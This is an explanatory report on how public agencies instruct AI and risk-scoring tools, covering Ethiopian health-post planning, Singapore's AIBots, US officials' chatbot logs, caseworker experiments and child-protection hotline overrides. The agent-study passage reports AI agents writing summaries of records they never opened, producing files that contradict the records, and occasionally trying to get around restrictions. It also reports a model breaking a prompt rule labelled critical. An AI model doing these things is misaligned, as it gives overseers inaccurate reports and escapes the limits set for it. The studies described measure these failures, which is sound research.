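Simulated scores are only estimates, so Verma and colleagues calculated how much scoring errors could worsen the choice of candidate. Let α be the accuracy of the scores, so that each estimate lies between α times the true score and 1/α times the true score. The chosen candidate then falls short of the best one in the pool by at most a fraction 1 − α², or 19 percent when α = 0.9. Suppose the best candidate is worth 10 but is scored at 9. A candidate worth only 8.1 could also be scored at 9, and the selector might choose it. α is squared because both candidates' scores can be wrong. The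 bound doesn't guarantee that the pool contains a good option or that the scorer has interpreted the sentence correctly.

### Health posts in Ethiopia

The Social Choice Language Model still replaces the programme's objective with a new one, whereas *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps the original and lets instructions adjust it. A language model writes a small bonus for favoured groups, which the program adds to the existing reward. The method is intended to handle requests such as "slightly prefer", but its effect can be large. In a simulation with 800 mothers, favouring those on low incomes raised their share of calls from 22 to 75 percent, with some loss of engagement.

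The limit on the size of the bonus was only a line in the prompt. The automatic feedback was also faulty. In a published run that favoured older mothers, their share of calls passed the 50 percent target in the first round, but the feedback still recommended a larger bonus "to reach 50% coverage".

The Ethiopian planning system builds on this work but puts its main limit on staff instructions in the algorithm. The Ministry of Health plans more than 2,000 new or upgraded health posts, with services such as childbirth and postnatal care. Each costs $300,000 to $400,000 before staff and equipment (Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia*), so planners must decide which places come first. The base objective is the number of people within two hours' walk of a suitable facility. Planners' advice can add other concerns, such as difficult terrain or districts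 in poor health.

*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* describes how the system combines the two:

1. A "greedy" algorithm chooses sites one at a time, always taking the site that brings the most additional people within reach.
2. A language model receives the number of posts in each district along with the planners' advice. It may move one or two posts to other districts.
3. The algorithm chooses exact sites again, using the new district numbers as a guide.
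4. The language model sees how coverage changed and writes instructions for its next attempt, and the process repeats from step 2.

Two settings between 0 and 1 limit the advice in step 3. The first, α, is the share of choices that the algorithm must check against the base objective. The second, β, is how close an advised site must come to the best site available. If the advised site adds fewer than β times as many people as the best site, the algorithm takes the best site instead.

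In a small published example, the language model wants all three new posts in one district, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5. A quarter of three posts, rounded up, is one, so only the first choice needs a check:

| Post | People added by the best site anywhere | People added by the best site in the advised district | Site chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Best site anywhere, because 4 is less than half of 10 |
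| 2 | 8 | 4 | Advised district |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | Advised district |

The algorithm overrules the advice once and then follows it, even when another site would add more than twice as many people.

These checks guarantee that the final plan covers at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the population that the best possible plan would cover. With both settings at 1, this minimum is 63 percent, the standard guarantee for greedy algorithms of this kind. It drops to 22 percent with α = 0.25 and β = 1, to 12 percent in the three-post example, and to zero at α = 0.

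The researchers tested the system on data from the Afar, Somali and Benishangul Gumuz regions. Plans that followed the advice more closely covered fewer people, and raising α generally reversed this. Every plan in the main experiment met the guarantee, but this is no achievement because α was set to 0.

The advice came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, not from Ethiopian planners. The model wrote 20 sentences on behalf of four imaginary experts who contradicted one another, and it also wrote the code that scored how well each plan followed the advice. The formula adds up the scores for all the sentences, which is the utilitarian rule again, so a plan could score well while ignoring everything that one expert said.

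The prompt included a rule, labelled "critical", that no district could fall below the number of posts already planned for it in earlier years. The language model sometimes broke this rule, more often as the minimums grew, and the program then had to prompt it to try again.

Choo and colleagues provide evidence on real planners, using a companion tool without a language model. They had the greedy algorithm choose sites from scratch for the same number of posts that planners had already built in the same three regions, and its choices covered more people. In 25 districts, however, keeping some of the planners' sites and letting the algorithm choose the rest covered more people than either did alone. In one of these districts, the combined plan beat the algorithm by about 2 percent and the planners by about 20 percent. The researchers kept the best of ten runs and measured only coverage, so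 they gave planners no credit for any other reason they had for choosing a site.

A minimum for total coverage does not guarantee coverage in any particular district, so the companion tool lets a region set minimum shares for individual districts. For example, a region can give more posts to districts where many women give birth at home without skilled help. When the researchers removed these minimums, at least one district that had one got no new post. They present the tool as a proof of concept rather than official policy.

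### Who sets the limits

Limiting the objectives that staff can set is a useful safeguard, but whoever chooses the limits holds part of the discretion. In the Social Choice Language Model, the user chooses them. If the health worker who types the prompt can also switch from the egalitarian to the utilitarian rule, or leave out the request about side effects, the limits barely constrain her. A manager could fix both in advance, although the published design does not require it. In Ethiopia, the researchers let "stakeholders" choose α and β and expect regions to choose different values. A regional official who sets α to 0 removes the floor for everyone in the region.

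Neither design includes a list of forbidden goals. Half of the priorities that Verma and colleagues tested favoured the high end of a characteristic, including high income, and the system handled them like the rest. An agency that considers such a goal unacceptable would have to block it separately.

An explicit rule makes the choice easier to examine. An auditor who had the 20 candidates, their scores and the rule could work out why the system chose one candidate over another, which was not possible with the Decision-Language Model.

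Designers can also return the final choice to a person. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (Straitouri, Kim and Tambe, 2026) proposes that a language model draft many versions of a planning problem and an evaluator rank them, so that a decision-maker sees only a shortlist. If the evaluator ranks the drafts exactly as people would, a shortlist of four contains the best four. If only the drafting model is reliable, meaning that it produces better drafts more often, the shortlist still contains at least one of the best four under suitable settings. The tests used another language model as the judge instead of human decision-makers. The guarantee also assumes that people share a single ranking of the drafts, but advocates for older women and advocates for low-income women may rank them differently.

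Suppose the system picks X, and an older woman misses a call she would have received under Y. The health worker can truthfully say that she asked for both groups. The woman missed the call because someone chose to maximize the sum of the gains rather than the lowest gain, and that person may have been a manager who set the rule months before anyone typed the prompt.

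## Chatbots and agents that officials instruct themselves

The Indian and Ethiopian designs have run only in simulation or on past data, but civil servants elsewhere already give AI plain-language instructions at work. Most of them ask for text, such as a letter, a summary or an explanation of a rule, rather than a ranking. The result usually matters less to any one client than a ranking would, but the model still has to fill in whatever the official left out of the instructions.

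### Building a bot in Singapore

Any public officer in Singapore can build a chatbot for colleagues without writing code, using AIBots, a platform run by the Government Technology Agency (GovTech). The officer enters a name, an agency, a description and a set of instructions, and can upload internal documents for the bot to draw on. The instructions set the bot's tone and limits. They go into the system prompt, the standing text that a language model receives before any user's message. GovTech's *AIBots* advertises that the whole process takes less than 15 minutes.

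By February 2025, officers in 115 agencies had made 12,000 bots. In November 2025, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), told parliament that the number had passed 20,000. GovTech's *Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 officers in over 130 agencies have used AIBots or OwnselfGather, a separate platform, to build AI tools and case management systems.

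GovTech and the ministry describe mostly internal uses. Bots answer questions about human resources, explain budget and procurement procedures, draft speeches and sort survey comments. None of these uses involves deciding which member of the public gets a scarce service.

### Approval by level of risk

How early a bot's creator needs approval depends on the bot's risk. Under GovTech's *Getting Started* (2025), the creator of an ordinary bot can start testing it with a selected group of users straight away. High-risk bots, such as those involving health and safety, legal matters, critical infrastructure or security, need approval from the AI Development Group before this testing. Before sharing any bot across an agency or the whole government, the creator must submit test results and get approval.

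This puts a second person between a worker's instructions and the people they affect, which the town with six families lacked. But the creator first has to recognise that a bot is high-risk. A bot that ranked families for a support programme doesn't clearly match any of the four examples, although a careful officer might ask anyway. The published steps also tie approval to sharing a bot, and they include no new approval if its creator later adds a sentence to the instructions, even though that sentence could matter more than anything the reviewer saw.

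Approval also depends on the quality of the tests. GovTech advises creators to ask their bot common questions, judge the answers and collect feedback from users. This suits a bot that explains the leave policy, because the creator can look up the right answers. Agencies will find little ready-made help for testing AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1,300 papers that present tests for such agents. No single test met all of its criteria, which included realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness as well as performance.

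GovTech's guidance makes the creator of a bot responsible for following the rules and seeking approval. GovTech is also developing a registry of agents' owners and activities that would cover 150,000 public officers, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). The registry is part of a set of tools that some officers were testing in June 2026, with a wider release planned for later that year. National guidance also places duties on organisations. MDDI told parliament in 2026 that organisations deploying AI should have designated oversight roles and "meaningful human accountability".

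With a registry, a forum would know whom to question first. The named owner might still reply that the result came from a message that a colleague typed months after approval.

### Whose instruction comes first

A shared bot takes standing instructions from its creator and messages from each colleague who uses it. An agency could add standing instructions that apply to every bot. When these layered instructions conflict, the agency's should outrank the worker's message, because the agency has authority over policy and the worker usually doesn't.

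Suppose the town's standing instruction is that housing risk must always count for more than children's needs. The caseworker again types "children's needs should count for more". A system that puts the town's instruction first could still choose the milder weighting, three parts housing risk to two parts children's needs, which gives the places to D and B. A system that puts the caseworker's message first may swap the weights, which gives B's place to F.

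Developers train language models to give standing instructions priority, but training cannot guarantee it. The model in the Ethiopian planning tests of 2026 sometimes broke the rule labelled "critical". This result covers one model on one task, so it doesn't show how often models in general break such rules, but it adds to the case for checking limits outside the model. In the town, a line of ordinary code could reject any weights that put children's needs above housing, however the caseworker phrased the request.

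GovTech seems to have something similar in mind for agents. The Star reports that GovTech's security rules could stop an agent from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and that they stay in place when an agency switches to another supplier's AI tool. Software can enforce such rules because deleting a file is a single, visible action. An instruction to "treat applicants fairly" is harder to enforce this way because it doesn't name a specific action to check.

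### What American officials type

In the United States, public records laws have let outsiders read some officials' prompts. The broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from cities in Washington state. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes how a mayor's assistant gave the chatbot a state grant notice and asked it to write a letter for the mayor about the Lummi Nation's bid. The assistant also asked the chatbot to "include some facts about violence in native communities". About half the sentences in the final letter matched the chatbot's text fully or in part.

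The chatbot selected the facts for a subject the assistant had chosen. That selection was a small decision, but it shaped what the mayor's office told a funder about a community. Rystrøm and colleagues call such choices about what to include and how to present it "discretionary micro-decisions".

*GovChat* collects such logs on a larger scale, with 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026. They come from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. Officials used chatbots for policy analysis in 651 threads, for contracting in 508 and for public outreach in 319, as well as for ordinary office work such as drafting emails. *GovChat* also catalogues chatbots in 53 federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments, using press releases and records requests.

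Errors appeared in 19 percent of the legal citations that the chatbots generated. A lawyer can catch a wrong citation by looking it up. *GovChat* also warns of "delegation of value-laden judgment to chatbots", which is harder to catch because no reference book can correct a value judgment. The phrase would cover an official who asks which of two neighbourhoods deserves a new clinic, rather than which meets the published criteria.

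The public cannot always see these exchanges. In Pennsylvania, the broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. The governor's office refused, saying the chats were personal working notes and internal deliberations. In February 2026 the state's Office of Open Records largely agreed, so many of these prompts will probably stay private, WPSU (2026) reported. Journalists and clients could not read those prompts, though a supervisor or auditor still might.

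### Help with the rules: caseworkers in Los Angeles

Explaining eligibility rules is a much easier task for a chatbot than setting priorities, because experts can agree on the right answers. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, relied on this agreement to measure how chatbot suggestions affect caseworkers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. Two experts had confirmed the correct answers.

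A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone and answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. The other 94 saw a suggestion with each question. Language models generated the suggestions, and the researchers selected and fixed them in advance to set the suggestions' overall accuracy at levels from 53 to 100 percent. Caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70 percent. The gain was 27 percentage points with the best suggestions and 8 points with the worst.

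The averages hide the harm that wrong suggestions did. The table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Only four of these questions were easy, so the first row is the least certain. Even so, many caseworkers apparently gave up their own correct answers when the screen showed different ones. They also rejected good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got only 65 percent right.

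Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between the perceived and actual accuracy of the chatbots' suggestions was only 0.04. This weakens the common assurance that a trained person will catch the model's mistakes.

The experiment grew out of a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that works on public services. The chatbot answers only from approved sources, cites them, and is meant to reply "I don't know the answer" when a question falls outside its scope. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that about 65 percent of the 61 caseworkers in a 14-week pilot used it, though use declined over time. The paper also reports a 40 percent gain in accuracy, close to the experiment's relative gain of about 43 percent (21 points over a 49 percent baseline).

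Nava's caseworkers could ask the chatbot anything, but people above them had set its sources and scope. If the chatbot misstates an income limit, the client, the caseworker and the agency can all compare its answer with the rule.

### Asking a model who should come first

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank households in St. Louis that had sought help with homelessness. The models used intake questionnaires from 2021 to 2024, which covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people.

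The prompt described transitional housing as scarce, mentioned household need, and asked the model to choose which of two households should get it. It gave no rule for comparing different kinds of need, such as a family living in a car and a family moving between friends' sofas. The researchers gave each model about 40 percent of all possible pairs and combined its answers into a full ranking. They did this twice for each model, with the same prompt and data.

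They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In the town example, the rankings before and after the caseworker's prompt correlate at −0.83, but that prompt asked for a change. The two St. Louis runs should have agreed closely, because nobody had asked for a change between them.

| Households | Two runs of Llama | Two runs of DeepSeek |
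|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The factors that appeared to drive the models' rankings also changed. For families, the factor that most raised a household's place was moving between sofas in Llama's first ranking and living in a car in its second. The rankings' correlations with the official vulnerability scores used in St. Louis all fell between −0.20 and 0.22.

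To keep the data private, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers. Stronger systems had long overtaken both, and better models may well be more consistent. The official scores are also a poor benchmark, so disagreeing with them is not always a mistake. Critics have said the scores are biased, and for families and young people they barely predicted who received intensive help.

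A second experiment used ten published pairs of households and could include larger models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0. In one version, eight models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, and each model was fairly consistent in which household it prioritised. Seven favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk one, which is closer to the American policy of helping the most vulnerable first. An agency that switched between these models could therefore reverse its priorities without anyone editing the prompt.

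A model that always favours the lower-risk household is easier to audit than one whose ranking changes between runs, but even then the agency did not choose that priority.

### Vague and explicit instructions

Agents have more to decide than chatbots, because they also choose which files to open and what to do next. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models folders of invented public-service records. The four scenarios were a participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways, and an expert in each field checked that the records were plausible. Each folder contained unresolved issues, such as a pending review, a gap in the data or a group receiving less than its share.

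An agent could list, read and write files, run simple code, or stop. Three of the instructions were open-ended: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". A fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files in the folder. Kozachek and Srivastava ran each combination of model, scenario and instruction 15 times, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps each. They later added 600 runs with an instruction closer to what a busy manager might type.

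| Instruction | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced a file or set itself a task |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 97% | 19% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | 90% | 19% |
| Write a summary | 50% | 86% |

The middle row covers the nine models that also took part in the main experiment. With vague instructions, the agents read a lot but did little. When given an explicit task, they usually produced the output requested. But half of them wrote their summary without opening the records they were meant to summarise, and a manager who received it would have no reason to suspect it.

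In 80 percent of the open-ended runs, the agent reached the step or time limit without writing anything. In 9 percent, it wrote something specific that agreed with the records, and in 1.4 percent it wrote something that contradicted them, such as a wrong budget figure. Agents rarely tried to get around their restrictions.

None of the ten models was among the strongest of 2026. Most were small or inexpensive, and the best known were GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, so the finding that agents do little may soon be out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in the additional runs, worked on at least one piece of unfinished business in 87 percent of those runs. In 35 percent, it wrote a file that contradicted the records. If newer models are similarly active, an agency has less reason to worry that agents will do too little and more reason to check the figures they produce.

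The researchers' university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. The university counted contradictions, attempts to get around restrictions and invalid actions as failures. It chose Mistral Small, which was one of the least productive models but had written no contradicting files. When that model had no task, it tended to output a statement that it needed one.

### Who answers for a choice that nobody made

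Suppose a caseworker in the town types "sort out this week's applications", and the system puts the six families in order. The instruction gives no criterion for ranking them, so the model has supplied one. The model can produce a justification on request, but it cannot face consequences, so by Bovens's definition it cannot be the accountable actor and someone else has to give the account.

The caseworker is the obvious candidate for accountability, having typed the instruction and accepted the list. Thompson's view of ignorance counts against the excuse "I didn't know how it would rank them", since anyone who asks for a ranking without giving a criterion should expect the system to apply one. And if the caseworker had no authority to decide that children matter more than housing, they could not give the model that authority by leaving the instruction vague.

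But blaming the caseworker for everything would be unfair. Every short instruction leaves something open, and the frontline workers Lipsky described never had enough time. The Los Angeles experiment suggests that even experienced staff often cannot tell when advice is wrong, and a bad priority is harder to spot than a wrong answer about income limits. Managers also may not have told staff what they can ask for. In a British survey that Kozachek and Srivastava cite, 45 percent of public-service professionals said people in their area of work used generative AI, but only 32 percent reported clear guidance on it.

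Describing the failure narrowly, as Thompson recommends, helps identify who should answer for it. If the agency let staff request rankings without stating a priority, the managers who allowed this should answer for it, along with anyone who approved the bot without running the same cases twice. If a standing instruction did state a priority and the model did not follow it, the supplier and whoever tested the system should explain the failure. The caseworker answers for going beyond the guidance or passing on a list that was plainly wrong. To tell these cases apart, a forum needs a record of the model version and every layer of instructions in force that day.

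An agency can also stop the model from making the choice. In 32 percent of the open-ended runs in *Read and Ignore*, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to ask for one, so the researchers recorded most of these runs as inaction. An agency could give a system for ranking families a way to ask, and require it to do so whenever an instruction contains no priority. The caseworker would then have to name one or refer the question to someone with the authority to decide.

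## Child-protection hotlines in the United States: overriding a score and asking a supervisor

When someone phones the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener gathers information on the family and recommends whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a statistical model has also scored most of these families. If the score is very high, the county investigates by default, and only a supervisor can decide otherwise.

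Staff can override the model's scores, but they cannot change its objective, which is the outcome it predicts. Still, the county has had its supervisor-approval rule for years and researchers have studied the results closely, so the rule provides some of the best evidence on whether a second person's approval is a useful safeguard.

### How the Allegheny tool works

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years of a report. Its developers analysed nearly 77,000 past reports and about 800 items of county data, such as earlier contact with child welfare, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and the household's highest score counts.

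The tool covers reports that the county is free to dismiss, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Reports of physical or sexual abuse lead to an investigation regardless of the score.

Very high and low scores set a default. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the software selects no investigation. A supervisor can reverse either default. For all other families, the screener sees the number and the software sets no default. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence their findings.

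Under this escalation rule, a screener who thinks a high-scoring family needs no visit cannot close the report alone. The county's data also identify the screener and supervisor on each report, so a body reviewing the decision knows whom to ask for an explanation. The county still uses the tool, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents it as a support for professional judgement.

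### How supervisors used the rule

Supervisors often reverse the defaults. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that in the tool's first two years, staff investigated only 61 percent of the reports it marked for automatic investigation. The county replaced the model in November 2018 and introduced the two protocols. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) found that staff investigated 82 percent of high-risk cases over about a year from October 2019.

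The table shows what happened to the children within 180 days. A child whom people reported more than once can appear more than once.

| Default and decision | Cases | New report | Removal from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, investigated | 4,185 | 39.6% | 9.3% |
| High risk, not investigated (override) | 928 | 36.4% | 2.8% |
| Low risk, not investigated | 1,402 | 17.3% | 0.3% |
| Low risk, investigated (override) | 339 | 18.6% | 2.7% |

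Staff overrode the default in 18 percent of high-risk cases and 19 percent of low-risk ones. These rates are approximate because they include families who already had an open case, and the county usually investigates new reports about those families anyway.

Courts removed about 26 children from their homes in the 928 high-risk cases that staff closed without an investigation, a much lower rate than among the families they investigated. The lower rate is not clear evidence that the overrides were sound, because removal usually follows an investigation, and a child whom nobody visits is less likely to be removed, whatever the conditions at home. The overrides look worse when judged by new reports, because the high-risk families whom staff left alone were reported again almost as often as those they investigated.

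A comparison with earlier years is more encouraging. Before the tool, staff dismissed about half of the cases that would have counted as high-risk, and courts removed 7.1 percent of the children in those dismissed cases within 180 days. After the default came in, staff dismissed far fewer high-risk cases, and the removal rate fell to 2.8 percent. The default may have led supervisors to save their overrides for safer families, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes and the pandemic.

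### Whether staff noticed wrong scores

A software fault soon after the launch let researchers see how staff respond to wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros in place of the correct values, so the screen showed scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff saw and did. Its data covered 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice.

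Staff seem to have caught many of the errors. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. These extra visits look justified, because the agency later provided services in more than half of them, compared with 15 percent for the others.

Staff caught fewer errors at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 percent of the families that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. Most errors were small, so many of the wrongly marked families were probably close to the cut-off, and a visit may have been reasonable. Only a supervisor could waive an investigation, and the study cannot show whether this requirement prevented bad overrides or discouraged good ones.

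The screeners also had two advantages that may not last. They could open the underlying records, which still showed the correct history, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well.

### Black and white children

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who saw the scores investigated 62 percent of Black children and 53 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points. The researchers concluded that workers had reduced the algorithm's racial disparity.

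The county then told the researchers about errors in the data and supplied a corrected version. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and found gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points, so the main result held. But the tool alone, which had looked more accurate than the staff, now looked slightly less accurate, and the researchers no longer claim that either is better.

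A deeper problem is that the tool has never decided alone, so the "algorithm alone" figures depend on an assumption about which scores would trigger an investigation. They match a rule of investigating every child with a score in the "high" band. The corrected data make it possible to work out the gap under other cut-offs:

| Who would get an investigation | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
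|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| All "high" scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| All "high" and "medium" scores | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |
| Actual decisions by staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was smaller for staff than for the tool under all three rules, but how much smaller depends on the cut-off. It is also unclear whether staff were correcting the tool, because they may have carried on much as before. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 50.5 percent of Black children and 42.7 percent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points.

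The county concludes almost the opposite, that the tool made staff decisions more equal. Its summary cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who used reports outside the tool's scope as a comparison. They estimated that the tool cut the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

When Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for risk scores and other differences between the children, the gap narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 points, a change that could be due to chance. Without adjustment, it widened from 6.7 to 13.5 points. The results probably differ because Black children were more often in the high-risk group, for which investigation had become the default. If so, adjusting for the score hides part of the tool's effect. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because nobody knows how common maltreatment really is in each group.

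### Why staff set scores aside

Douglas County, Colorado, uses a similar score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues obtained verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions there. They found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When their decision and the score differed, caseworkers said the algorithm put too much weight on the family's history and on certain risk factors, and did not account for context. The researchers found no principled resistance to algorithms among the caseworkers.

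These explanations are plausible, since such models rely heavily on past records. But a caseworker can say "it doesn't know the context" about any family, even without a good reason, so a supervisor who has to approve an override should ask which fact the score leaves out.

Requiring a supervisor's approval may discourage justified overrides as well as careless ones. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They did not know which data it used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out, which could also become a way to get a different score. No study has randomly assigned which screeners need approval, so the size of this effect is unknown.

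### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether giving workers a score helps children in Larimer County, also in Colorado. Their trial, reported in *Better Together?*, ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five people, each led by at least one supervisor, met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal, while for the rest the screen showed no score. Using the score was voluntary, but the teams wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

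The researchers then tracked the children through statewide hospital records. Children in the score group had 21 percent fewer admissions with injuries, or 0.03 fewer per child against an average of 0.17 (p = 0.068). They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can signal maltreatment (p = 0.046). The injury result is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the index result only just is. Still, these outcomes are better evidence than Allegheny's removal figures because they do not depend on the child-protection agency's decisions.

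The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, and they did not visit more of the high-scoring families when they had it, so following the score does not explain their result. The score was based on the family's history, not the current allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that a quick summary of the history left teams more time to consider what had changed at home.

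Grimon and Mills also estimated that an algorithm deciding alone, or a rule requiring investigation above a cut-off score, would probably have done worse than teams given the score. The estimate supports Allegheny's choice of a default that supervisors can reverse, but it comes from a simulation because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide.

The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

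### Bail judges and harmful overrides

Overrides by American bail judges have a worse record. Kentucky gave judges a recommended default based on a defendant's risk score. Albright found that judges imposed harsher conditions than the default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones (cited in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). The judges' discretion therefore widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

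*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, while a minority did better. An average across all judges would hide that minority, and a general right to override would also protect the judges who do worse when they override.

The setting may explain some of the difference from Colorado. Grimon and Mills think it helped that Colorado's workers had information the model lacked and decided in a group; a bail judge normally decides alone. People may also follow advice too readily (automation bias) or only when it fits a stereotype (selective adherence).

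The practical lesson for supervisors is to review each worker's record of overrides as well as the case at hand. Allegheny County plans to give screeners feedback on when their overrides improve or weaken decisions. This is difficult because the agency learns little about families it never visits.

### A budget for exceptions

An agency could also limit how often staff may depart from a recommendation. Pokharel, Das and Fowler worked out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of exceptions in *Budgeting Discretion* (2026). In their model, two households compete for one place in each period. The standing rule gives it to the needier household, but the caseworker can see how much more the other would benefit.

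The caseworker should use an exception when

gain now ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of decisions left, including this one, k is the number of exceptions left, and V is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining decisions. The right-hand side is the value of saving an exception for a later decision.

Suppose that one exception has to last for two decisions. Each time, there is a half chance that the rule already makes the best choice, a quarter chance that an exception would gain 2 units of benefit, and a quarter chance that it would gain 10. An exception saved for the final decision is worth, on average,

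0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3

The caseworker should therefore pass up a gain of 2 today but take a gain of 10. If every gain were twice as large, the saved exception would be worth 6 and the choices would stay the same, so the best timing depends on how the gains vary rather than on their overall size. It makes sense to wait if rare cases bring enormous gains, and to use exceptions early if most gains are similar.

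The researchers compared this theory with homelessness placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Staff there had no formal budget and no algorithm, so the researchers inferred a usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it. The odds of a departure were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. When places in transitional housing had recently opened as people left, staff were less likely to send a household to a shelter if the inferred rule favoured transitional housing. Pokharel and colleagues treat these patterns as descriptive because staffing and the mix of cases could also explain the Monday peak.

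The study therefore shows how to ration exceptions, but it does not show whether a cap improves decisions. A cap would make staff think about which cases matter most, but once they had used their last exception, they could not make one for a family who arrived later with an excellent case. Allegheny's rule avoids this problem because a supervisor can approve an override at any time.

### When one change affects every case

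Most of the good results in child protection came from people who had information about a particular family that the model lacked. In the town with six families, the caseworker has such information about family D. If the caseworker overrides the list for D, a supervisor can read both families' files and decide whether D should take B's place. A prompt that favours children's needs also reorders families the caseworker has never met, and the caseworker's knowledge of D does not help in ranking them.

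Screeners' ability to spot wrong scores may not help them spot a wrong objective either. Allegheny's screeners could check a faulty score against the family's records. After a change of objective, they would find no sign of a problem in family A's file, because any mistake would be in the new priority, not in the score.

A supervisor who had to approve the prompt would therefore need different material: the new weights, a list of everyone who would gain or lose a place, and some files from both groups. The supervisor would also need authority to set priorities, which someone trusted to judge single cases may not have.

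Allegheny County has changed its tool's objective. The first version predicted both removals and new reports to the hotline. Later versions dropped new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. In October 2019 the county also extended the low-risk default. It had covered scores of 10 or less when every child was at least 12 years old, and the change extended it to scores of 12 or less when every child was at least 7. Screeners could not have made either change while handling a call, and the department attributes its policy changes mainly to its leadership, with input from frontline staff and data analysis.

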